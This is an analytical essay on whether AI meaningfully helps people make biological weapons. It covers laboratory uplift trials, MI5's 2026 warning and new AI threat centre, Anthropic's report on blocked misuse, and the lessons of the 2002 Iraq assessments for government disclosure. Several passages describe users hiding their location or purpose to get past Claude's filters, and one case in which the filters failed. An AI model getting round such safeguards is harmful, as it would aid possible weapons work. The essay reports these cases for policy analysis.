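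After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85 percent. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step of a task usually misses all the later ones too. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and keep going.

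How the participants used AI may explain part of the weak result. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a photograph. AISI has found that models are very good at giving advice based on photographs. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

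A smaller trial at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, had a similar result. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a routine genetic engineering task. Some used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the others used only the internet. Those with o1 did slightly better, but ten people are too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

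AISI found that AI multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. If AI had increased novices' odds of completing Active Site's core sequence by the same factor, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, rather than four.

One reason is that someone can write a good plan without understanding it, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know that the cells are dying.

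AI can also add less to lab work than to written planning because the internet already helps more with lab work. A novice without AI can watch a video that shows how to hold the equipment, but has to assemble a written plan from scattered sources, which is slow and difficult.

Models gave usable step-by-step advice on growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Growing cells is the easiest of the tasks, so even excellent advice on it does little to help a novice who has to succeed at all of them.

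The last of these reasons is probably the most out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only on the 28th day of the trial. Those models are now about a year and a half old. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly carry out biological design work by themselves. Active Site did not test such agents. Choosing the right sequences is computer work, so newer models may have improved most at the task where the older ones fell short. Watching a flask and keeping it free of contamination have probably changed less. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

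Even a perfect repeat of the experiment would leave out much of what an attacker has to do, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants attempt several tasks separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt to connect such results to actual danger. Its forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if novices with poor laboratory skills account for only part of that risk. But forecasters had expected 27 percent of Active Site's AI group and 12 percent of its internet group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups, and they expected AI to help much more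 than it did.

### How the official wording holds up

The evidence easily supports the British government's statement in Annex B that AI "can be used to assemble knowledge". The newer written trials also show people doing better with AI than with the internet, which Annex B did not claim.

The British government also judged in 2023 that AI's impact was "still limited", and a senior DHS official said in July 2024 that AI had "not yet" made a chemical or biological threat easier to create. The RAND and OpenAI trials are consistent with both statements, but they support the British one better because they could easily have missed a small effect. Neither statement fits the help that the models of 2026 give with planning on paper, but "still limited" fairly described the help that the models of mid-2025 gave novices in a laboratory.

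The AI group's faster progress with cells gives some support to Annex B's claim that AI "could accelerate" the fall in practical barriers. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor. This barrier was evidently lower than they had thought, even without AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak make a similar argument about the simplest kinds of misuse.

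AISI's statement that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" is therefore also true of novices without AI. AISI's judgment that barriers "are eroding" is well supported for written work, but in the one large public laboratory trial, the effect of AI was small enough to be hard to detect.

Experts' forecasts for Active Site's supervised trial were far off, which is a reason for caution about official reports that rely on consulting experts, as the 2024 DHS report did. Experts could be just as wrong, in either direction, about a terrorist group.

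None of these laboratory trials included trained scientists, so no public laboratory experiment supports or refutes an official claim that AI helps a state's weapons programme or a group with a skilled biologist. Anthropic's recent trials suggest that AI helps trained scientists write better plans, and they are more likely than novices to spot a wrong sequence and ask a useful question about a failed experiment.

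## MI5's 2026 warning and the AI Threat Assessment Centre

On 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, said in his annual speech on threats to Britain that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to prepare attacks. Trials with volunteers can't provide this kind of evidence. McCallum was most worried about AI's potential to help with biological weapons, though he said this had not happened yet. He also announced a new centre inside MI5 to assess threats from AI.

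A month earlier, Anthropic had described five cases in which people asked its Claude models for help with biological work that might have been useful for weapons. The British and American assessments had contained no such cases.

### Two claims in one speech

Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, quotes McCallum: "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies." Reconnaissance here means studying a target before attacking it. "Caught" implies that MI5 has actual cases, which makes this better evidence of intentions than anything in Annex B. But "seeking to" describes attempts, so it would include a terrorist who asked a chatbot about a building and got a wrong answer. "Attack methodologies" could mean anything from choosing a vehicle to mixing an explosive. The press accounts give no number of cases and don't connect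 this claim with CBRN weapons.

Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum was most worried that terrorists might in future use AI to develop bioweapons, perhaps with pathogens that don't exist today. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes an ambiguous phrase in its headline. Stakes are what people stand to lose, so strictly the phrase means that an attack could do more harm, but most listeners probably took it to mean that an attack would also become easier or more likely.

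It is also unclear what has not happened yet. McCallum might have meant that nobody has carried out a biological attack with AI's help, that AI has not given any terrorist much help towards one, or that MI5 has not caught anyone trying. Only the last would be evidence about intentions. MI5 could know of several people who had asked a chatbot about pathogens and still truthfully say that AI had not changed the stakes.

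Someone can reasonably worry most about an event they consider very unlikely. If, hypothetically, a biological attack had a 0.1 percent chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, while a knife attack had a 50 percent chance and would kill four, the expected deaths would be 100 from the biological attack and two from the knife attack. Readers can therefore infer little from McCallum's ranking about how likely he thinks a biological attack is. The ranking is also compatible with the government's 2023 judgment that supply chains would almost certainly still impede terrorists.

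Some news reports made the speech sound firmer than it was. The summary of *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) describes terrorists as "already exploiting" AI for attack capabilities, whereas the speech described attempts to do so. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported a warning that AI could supercharge a wide array of threats from states and terrorists, but in the passage that Reuters and Constantin quote, McCallum used "supercharging" for the contest between cyber attackers and defenders.

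### Reactions to the speech

Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, mocked the speech most sharply, writing that it "read like the script of a spy movie" and citing its passages on AI-enabled drones and bioweapons. This is a complaint about tone, and a danger that sounds dramatic can still be real. But McCallum made the speech easier to mock by giving the public no evidence on bioweapons.

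In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, said that AI deserved its prominent place in the speech and that the new centre made sense. Her example was a propaganda news programme with an AI-generated presenter, which Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. This is good evidence that extremists use AI, but little evidence about weapons, because making a video requires no laboratory work. Pandith also thought McCallum had understated a different danger, the role of algorithms in radicalising young people.

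Filippa Lentzos of King's College London disagreed with his emphasis on terrorists. According to Constantin, she told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and doesn't remove the need for it. She added that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers.

MI5's own account of its terrorism cases gives her some support. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that McCallum described extreme right-wing terrorism as an online phenomenon that tends to "skew young", and mentioned an investigation of a 13-year-old in Britain. A 13-year-old could learn a lot from a chatbot, but is very unlikely to have a laboratory, a supplier or the patience for months of failed experiments. The same investigation helped a foreign partner of MI5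 prevent a lethal attack, so young suspects can still be dangerous with ordinary weapons.

McCallum may simply have been speaking about the people MI5 watches most closely. Foreign weapons laboratories are mainly a matter for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026) reported on 5 December that MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, had told a conference in Doha that the service was working to identify potential risks linked to the development of chemical and biological weapons. The report gives no findings from that work.

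### The change since October 2025

McCallum's speech a year earlier was mainly about other threats. MI5 (2025) introduced it as an account of the biggest shifts in its mission since the attacks of 11 September 2001, with near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from states. The AI passage that made headlines was about systems that escape human control. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that McCallum said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but insisted he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

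He returned to that subject in 2026, warning that people have never faced an actor smarter than themselves. This time he also ranked the ways people might misuse AI, with bioweapons at the top. In 2025 he had described officials starting to think about the risk, and he now announced an organisation to assess it.

AI models improved a great deal in those 12 months, and the public evidence that they help people with written biological work grew stronger. McCallum could have reached the new ranking by reading published research, so it doesn't by itself show that MI5 had received alarming reports about bioweapons. Readers can't tell whether he had also seen secret reporting.

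### A third assessment centre inside MI5

McCallum called the new body the AI Threat Assessment Centre, or AITAC. It sits inside MI5. Constantin reports that it draws on experts from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is meant to produce all-source assessments, and McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

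AITAC is MI5's third centre of its kind, after the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) and a unit for threats from states. AI makes a group's capability, one of the factors JTAC weighs, harder to judge. A terrorist group usually becomes more capable by recruiting, training or buying something, all of which MI5 may notice. When a company releases a better model, every group with an internet connection may become slightly more capable that day without doing anything. Analysts who know the groups well could miss this unless someone who tests models tells them.

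The choice of partners suggests that AITAC will spend much of its time on crime and hacking, since two of the three work in those areas. Only AISI is known for testing models on biology and chemistry. Constantin's list does not include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has worked on chemical and biological defence for decades. AITAC could still consult the laboratory, since AISI already has an arrangement to work with it.

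McCallum said the centre would give government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. That would help a minister who has to decide quickly, but it could also hide disagreement, which is useful to know about when the evidence is thin. The American agencies published their split over the origin of COVID-19, and readers learned more from it than they would have from a compromise. AITAC can avoid the problem if its analysts state how confident they are and record serious dissent, but the accounts of the launch don't mention how they will handle either.

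Those accounts don't mention any published AITAC assessment either, or a promise to publish one. The centre was less than two months old in early December 2026, and McCallum described its audience as the government. JTAC is one precedent for making such work public. Its reports are secret, but the terrorism threat level it sets is public. A single level for AI would be too crude, because helping with fraud and helping with bioweapons have little in common. A short yearly statement on each, with a probability and a confidence rating, would give readers more than they have now and need not reveal any source.

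### What intelligence and model tests could answer together

Some of the most important questions require both MI5's knowledge of dangerous people, which cannot all be learned by testing models, and AISI's knowledge of models, which cannot all be learned from informants.

| Question | From intelligence | From model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Would the advice a suspect received have worked? | The conversation, if police find it on a seized device | Whether the answer was correct, and whether a search engine would have given it |
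| Who gains most from a new model? | Each group's skills, money and materials | Which steps the model helps with, and how much it helps people at each skill level |
| Do safeguards stop real suspects? | Which models they use and how they try to get round the filters | How hard the filters are to break |
| What should investigators watch for? | What suspects buy and whom they contact | Which steps remain difficult even with AI |

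The second question matters most for the overall risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AISI finds that AI raises a group's chance of making a biological weapon fivefold, from 1 to 5 percent if the group has a trained biologist and from 0.01 to 0.05 percent if it does not. Suppose also that MI5 knows of 20 groups that want such a weapon. The chance that at least one of them succeeds with AI's help is about 1 percent if none has a biologist and about 11 percent if two do. Even a perfect test of uplift and a count of the groups would not reveal this difference, because the uplift is fivefold and there are 20 groups in both cases.

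The combination could also be reassuring. MI5 might learn that every suspect who asked a chatbot about pathogens had used a weak model, received bad advice and given up. In that case, outsiders who saw only AISI's results for the best models would overestimate the present danger.

Even with both kinds of evidence, AITAC will have few cases to learn from because terrorists rarely attempt biological attacks. A handful of investigations could mislead analysts about what the next group will do. MI5 also can't see conversations with a downloaded model running on a private computer unless an informant mentions them or police seize the machine.

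### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic can see what people ask its chatbot, and its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Most of its seven subjects, such as fraud and propaganda, are unrelated to biology.

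*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) summarises the five biological cases. In each, people concealed which country they were in and sought Claude's help with work to enhance a pathogen or toxin. In the best-documented case, from May, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for "gain-of-function" research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. According to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz), Anthropic could tell that the work was to take place at a military research institute.

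Anthropic said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because similar work can lead to vaccines, and that it had erred on the side of caution. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz. Partly because of this uncertainty, the company withheld the names of the people and institutions, their countries and most details of the organisms. It did name countries in cases involving conventional weapons such as missiles and armed drones, placing three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

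Others were less careful. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. One case involved a military institute, which is some evidence of state involvement in that case, but armed forces also pay for vaccine research, and Klein himself did not go as far as Weber. The Washington Examiner even wrote that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons".

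The scientists' secrecy is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on what they were hiding. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it. Anthropic says these users also disguised the purpose of their research, which is stronger evidence against them. But the filters also stop legitimate biologists, some of whom may disguise harmless work to get an answer. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 ordinary scientists in blocked countries use Claude and 1 percent of them disguise their purpose, while 20 weapons scientists also use it and all disguise theirs. Of the 120 people hiding their purpose, 20, or one in six, would be working on weapons. A disguised purpose can therefore be a very good reason to close an account and still fall well short of proof that the user is working on weapons.

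The cases also provide little evidence about uplift, which Anthropic defines in the hacking section of its report as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. A blocked grant application caused no harm, so there is no uplift to measure. Even if Claude had helped, it would have drafted a funding request, which a scientist can do alone. All five cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic told Volz that its 2025 tests showed its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, and that its current models can do more.

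The cases do provide evidence about who makes these requests. The person in the May case was a scientist seeking funds for a laboratory project, much closer to Lentzos's well-resourced groups than to the lone terrorist in McCallum's speech. Five cases are too few to generalise from, and Anthropic says the report covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Investigators may also recognise a professional's detailed request more easily than a beginner's vague one. Still, Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed the report early, called the findings real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens. Her statement describes the worry fairly, but it assumes bad intent, which Anthropic could not establish.

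### Why a company published cases first

Anthropic had the evidence because its customers supplied it. A grant application sets out what a scientist plans to do, where, and why someone should fund it. A spy would normally have to steal such a document or recruit somebody who had read it, but Anthropic received it as an ordinary request. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that uses automated tools, tips from intelligence partners and public information to find suspicious activity, then investigates who is behind it. A government sees these conversations only if the company shares them or the law lets officials obtain them. Anthropic says it passed intelligence to authorities "where appropriate", but does not name them.

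The company could also act on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs. It closed the accounts without deciding whether the scientists were guilty, and it could describe the cases as worrying and unresolved. But McCallum committed MI5 to a view of the people concerned when he used the word "caught", and describing them in detail could prejudice a trial.

Anthropic said it published the report because it had a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and because it hoped to help other developers recognise similar patterns and governments understand new threats. It also had commercial reasons. Ortutay notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation two days before the report over how AI companies were behaving. A report about blocked misuse makes the company look both powerful and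 careful. It also supports keeping such models out of certain countries, and Weber used the findings to argue for that policy.

These motives are a reason to be wary of which cases Anthropic chose and how it described them. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the conversations took place, since Anthropic could have told a more flattering story by claiming to have stopped a bioweapons plot. But outsiders can't check the cases, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as suspicious, investigates it and chooses what to publish. Competitors may have seen similar requests and kept quiet, so a count of published cases reflects companies' willingness to disclose as much as misuse.

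Anthropic's report also revealed little about how the company had learned of the May case, because the scientist already knew that Anthropic ran the model and had refused the request. If MI5 or the CIA had heard about the same application from an informant at the institute, publishing it could have exposed the informant.

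## Why governments withhold evidence, and what the Iraq assessments of 2002 showed

Governments keep evidence about AI and CBRN weapons secret mainly to protect their sources, avoid teaching anyone how to cause harm, respect the confidentiality of AI companies and avoid provoking rival states. These are good reasons to hide many details, but they seldom justify hiding how likely analysts think a threat is, how confident they are, or that some of them disagreed.

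Iraq is the best case for judging what readers lose when a government withholds evidence. In 2002 the American and British governments published assessments of Iraq's weapons, and official inquiries later printed the secret wording beside the public wording.

### What each reason justifies

Publishing what an informant reported can be enough to identify them. If five people attended a meeting and a government reveals what someone said there, the other side has five suspects. Officials can therefore reasonably hide who told them something, how and when, and often the exact content. A confidence level, such as "we have low confidence in this judgment", is much safer to publish because it describes all the evidence at once and would not lead anybody to the informant.

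Publishing a judgment can sometimes help an adversary. In 2002 American officials omitted from their public paper a section on when Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, might use his weapons. One of them told investigators for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that the agencies had low confidence in those judgments, and that publishing them would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". The worry was sensible because the section was about one man, who would probably read it. But a particular terrorist group couldn't learn whether MI5 is watching it from a judgment about terrorists who lack a trained biologist.

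An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A list of the laboratory steps at which beginners fail, with the AI advice that got them past each one, would be hazardous even if none of it came from intelligence sources. Because the danger lies in the technical details, it does not justify withholding how many people took part in a trial or how many succeeded. Active Site published these figures, but AISI did not.

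If a government published a high probability that an AI-assisted attack would succeed, it might encourage someone to try one. But vague official warnings can also encourage people, and they lack a number that might deter a would-be attacker.

**Company confidentiality.** AI companies give government testers access voluntarily, so a testing body that embarrassed them could lose that access. The companies also have secrets to protect, such as unreleased models and weaknesses they have not yet fixed. These reasons expire once a model is on sale and the company has fixed the weakness, because little is left to protect except the company's reputation.

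Companies have also shown that they can tolerate some embarrassment. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton points out that Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a case where the company's filters did not block the user. Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation (making a pathogen weaker). Google published a report on a single user who had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. A government could give a company advance notice and a chance to request redactions without letting it suppress a result. Confidentiality can't explain why a government doesn't publish its own judgment of how likely an attack is.

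Warnings might also provoke rivals and so help to create the danger. Paxton argues that leaders act on their perceptions of a rival and usually assume the worst. When Americans describe AI as immensely powerful and call for keeping China out of its benefits, Chinese leaders might start to suspect American intentions on bioweapons too. They might then take precautions that look threatening to Washington, which political scientists call a security dilemma. Paxton presents this as a possibility and gives no example of it happening with AI, and he is more concerned with talk of AI superiority than with threat assessments. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists AI's effects on arms races and the methods for assessing its risks as subjects for future research, so specialists still seem to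 regard them as open.

If Paxton is right, governments should be slow to accuse a named state on thin evidence. But secrecy can frighten rivals too, and President Biden's planners had to consider that outsiders might misread classified AI tests as weapons development. An assessment that says only that something "could" happen lets a suspicious reader imagine the worst, while a low probability or a recorded dissent may be reassuring. It is harder to defend publishing a high probability as a way to reassure rivals, and a government with such an estimate may have to choose between warning its own public and calming a rival.

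### The American estimate and the white paper

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The intelligence agencies finished it within weeks, a process that one analyst said normally takes four to six months. In October they also released a public white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

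Officials had begun the white paper in May at the request of a White House committee. They later decided it needed a stronger summary and built one from the key judgments of the secret estimate. Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a July draft predates the estimate the white paper was supposed to summarise, and he considers the early drafting part of a campaign to win support for war.

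The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two texts sentence by sentence. "BW" in these extracts means biological warfare.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq "probably" had 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", for possible use against "the U.S. Homeland" |
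| Drones | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a dissent from Air Force intelligence | "Most analysts" take that view, with no account of the dissent |

In the public version of the secret assessment, officials kept the judgment that the stockpile probably existed but dropped the warning that analysts had very little evidence.

An official who oversaw the white paper said he had told the drafters to avoid "we" purely as a matter of style. He didn't know whether the paper would name an author, so it was unclear whom "we" would refer to. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that everything below was an assessment. His account may well be honest, but the committee found a 1998 white paper on the same subject in which officials used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 drafters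 could have avoided the pronoun without presenting judgments as facts.

The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official in charge of the estimate knew who had inserted the words about the American homeland when committee staff asked them. Another passage of the secret estimate did discuss attacks on the United States, but only as something Saddam might attempt if he feared for his regime's survival or wanted revenge. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the estimate's list of confidence levels, which puts whether he would mount such attacks under "low confidence".

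The white paper also obscured how divided the agencies were over aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. The tubes might serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium or, less alarmingly, as parts for artillery rockets. Officials wrote in the paper that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Four agencies held that view and two doubted it, but two of the four mainly collect intercepts and images and don't produce all-source analysis. The agencies that do were split two against two. The doubters included the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts.

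Officials told the committee that they never reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents, because a foreign government might learn which cover story sounds believable. The rule is reasonable in principle, but the white paper already revealed to Iraq that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the Department of Energy's name did little to hide the cover story, but it kept readers from learning that the best-qualified agency found the innocent explanation more likely.

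Most of the changes in the white paper, including the ones that mattered most, made Iraq look more dangerous or the evidence look firmer. Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told reporters that the changes "broke all in one direction", but some softened the claims. In the secret version, the analysts called the tubes and other purchases "compelling evidence" of a uranium programme, while in the white paper the attempts to buy tubes were only "of significant concern". The drafters also added "probably" to the list of chemical agents that Iraq was producing.

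Even a faithful public version would have misled people about the main point. The secret estimate stated flatly, and with high confidence, that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", so publishing the confidence levels would have given the public another reason to believe something false. Two CIA analysts later told the committee that they would have preferred a qualification there too. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the estimate's central judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reports behind them.

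Publishing the dissents would have helped more. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in the secret estimate that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. By March 2003, international inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived one. Minority views are not always right, but readers could see from this one exactly which piece of evidence to examine.

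### The British dossier

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which had never produced a public document before, took responsibility for it. In 2004 a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (the Butler Review), which set extracts from the JIC's secret assessments beside extracts from the dossier.

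In March 2002 the JIC described intelligence on Iraq's weapons and missiles as "sporadic and patchy". When Prime Minister Tony Blair presented the dossier to Parliament, he called the picture it gave "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The JIC had also written in March that it continued to judge that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear weapons programme, although there was "very little intelligence". In the dossier this became "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons".

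The dossier's most famous sentence stated that Iraq's military "are able to" deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. In a secret assessment of 9 September, the JIC had written that army units "could" have such munitions ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. The government's analysts had concluded that the underlying report referred to battlefield munitions moving from nearby stores to army units, which would be unremarkable. Neither text included this explanation, and some newspapers took the claim to be about ballistic missiles. A witness suggested to Butler's committee that the drafters should have written that a source "has claimed some weapons may be deployable" in that time and that the type of weapon was unclear, which would have protected the source just as well.

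Butler's committee saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the intelligence. It found that officials had made strenuous efforts to keep each statement within what the JIC had judged, and that the dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them. The dossier was misleading mainly because it left out the JIC's warnings that the evidence was thin. A reader who checked every sentence against the secret papers might have approved most of them and still been misled.

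The drafters also told readers that the need to protect sources limited the detail they could publish. The committee thought this might have led people to assume that "fuller and firmer intelligence" supported the judgments. MI6 later withdrew reports from one important source and came to seriously doubt another. Two sources that it still considered reliable had given a less worrying picture. Readers of assessments of AI could make the same mistake when a government says it can't publish its evidence.

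The review also weakens the case for keeping caveats secret. In July 2004, less than two years after the dossier, the Committee of Privy Counsellors published long extracts from JIC assessments and said it had ensured that none would harm national security. It also revealed that two human sources had supplied about two-thirds of the relevant reports in 2002, and that one of them knew about weapons stocks only from what others told him. Officials could evidently describe the quality of their sources without naming them. However, the government said the extracts would not set a precedent.

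### Reforms for insiders

The British government accepted Butler's conclusions and described its response in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). It enlarged the staff who draft JIC assessments by about a third, which included adding a team to challenge their reasoning. It also gave analysts better channels for dissent and created a professional head of intelligence analysis to improve methods and training. The office that now sets the British probability yardstick has a similar role.

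Another change addressed the missing warnings. According to the Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC in 2002, said that every JIC assessment since the Butler Review has carried a box on its front page describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Ministers see these caveats before they read the rest of the assessment, but the public may not see them, because the published version can leave the box out.

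The UK Government also produced a guide to the limitations of intelligence, which would have been very useful to newspaper readers in 2002, but kept it confidential and circulated it only among officials.

For public documents, the main promise was to separate the government's case from the JIC's assessment. Butler's committee had considered three ways of doing this:

- The government writes the document, asks the JIC to approve the intelligence in it, and says that it draws on intelligence without naming the JIC.
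- The government publishes its own document and shows the JIC's endorsement of the intelligence separately.
- The JIC publishes its own assessment with all the usual caveats, and leaves ministers to make their argument elsewhere.

The committee greatly preferred the first option because it would keep the JIC out of political controversy. Annex B of 2023 fits this option fairly well, since it refers generally to intelligence assessments and names no agency. This approach protects analysts, but readers can't tell which sentences the analysts stand behind. The third option would serve readers better. The committee acknowledged that it might make a document less persuasive, and called this "the price of using a JIC assessment".

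The American standards on confidence, sources and disagreement have not solved the problem for public versions either, since the Annual Threat Assessments omit confidence levels.

### Where the comparison fails

The Iraq assessments were about whether one government had certain weapons at a certain time, which soldiers and inspectors could check after the invasion. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons ready for use, and perhaps none at all. Assessments of AI uplift concern an unknown number of people, most of whom no agency has heard of, and a technology that changes every few months, so no search could settle whether a judgment made in 2026 was right.

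Much more of the evidence on AI can be public than was the case with Iraq. An ordinary scientist couldn't visit an Iraqi factory in 2002, but a university today can recruit novices, give half of them a chatbot and compare how the two groups perform. Such trials can reveal when an official claim about AI's capability is badly wrong.

In less than four months before the war, UN inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq and found little of what the assessments had led people to expect. Butler's committee was surprised that British officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence as these results came in. Officials who hold secret judgments about AI would repeat that mistake if they ignored good public trials that contradicted those judgments.

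The political pressure is different too. In 2002 both governments wanted public support for a firmer policy towards Iraq, so exaggeration was the obvious danger. A government today might exaggerate the risk to justify regulation or play it down to protect its AI industry. Analysts can also overcorrect for past mistakes without any political pressure. Butler's committee noticed that earlier underestimates of Iraq's weapons had influenced later assessments more than earlier overestimates had. Embarrassment over Iraq could now lead analysts to say too little about AI.

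The Iraq assessments are famous because they failed. The same review found that British intelligence work on weapons programmes in Libya, Iran and North Korea, and on the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan, had succeeded to varying degrees. The evidence withheld from other published assessments is therefore not necessarily as weak as the evidence on Iraq.

### How governments could disclose more

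The cheapest improvement would be to publish the confidence level, a general description of the sources and any serious dissent alongside each main judgment. An invented example for AI might be:

> We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on tests of AI models and on two human sources, neither of whom had direct knowledge. One of the five agencies involved considers the risk lower.

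The estimate on Iraq shows why publishing a confidence level alone is dangerous, since "high confidence" would only have made a false statement more convincing. Describing the sources makes such ratings easier to question. Officials may object that when an agency has only one or two sources, even giving the number could help an adversary find them. In that case, the agency could write "few" or "very limited" instead. The objection carries little weight for judgments based on tests of AI models, which don't depend on informants.

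A government could also ask cleared outsiders to compare the secret and public versions before publication and confirm that the public one kept every important caveat. The Butler Review suggests that this need not take long, since its committee of five examined much more material in about five months. But the government would choose the reviewers and control their access, and a reviewer who refused to approve a text might be unable to explain why in public. Reviewers would also need to assess the estimate itself, because checking only whether the white paper matched it would have restored "we judge" but left the false claim about weapons in place.

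Raj Panjabi wants outsiders to scrutinize the tests as well as the documents. His *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) argues that independent evaluators should attack AI models before release, so that the public doesn't have to rely on voluntary disclosure by companies. He also wants officials to agree in advance on which observable signs should trigger action, much as the National Academies had recommended. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, he advised against alerting the President immediately. His team had already agreed to watch for sustained transmission between people.

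For AI, one of Panjabi's triggers is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used a model to overcome an experimental problem that previously required expert judgment. Publishing such triggers would show readers what would change officials' minds, even if the evidence stayed secret. Attackers could also learn what to avoid, especially from a trigger as specific as a particular kind of purchase. A broader trigger would be safer to publish but easier for officials to reinterpret later.

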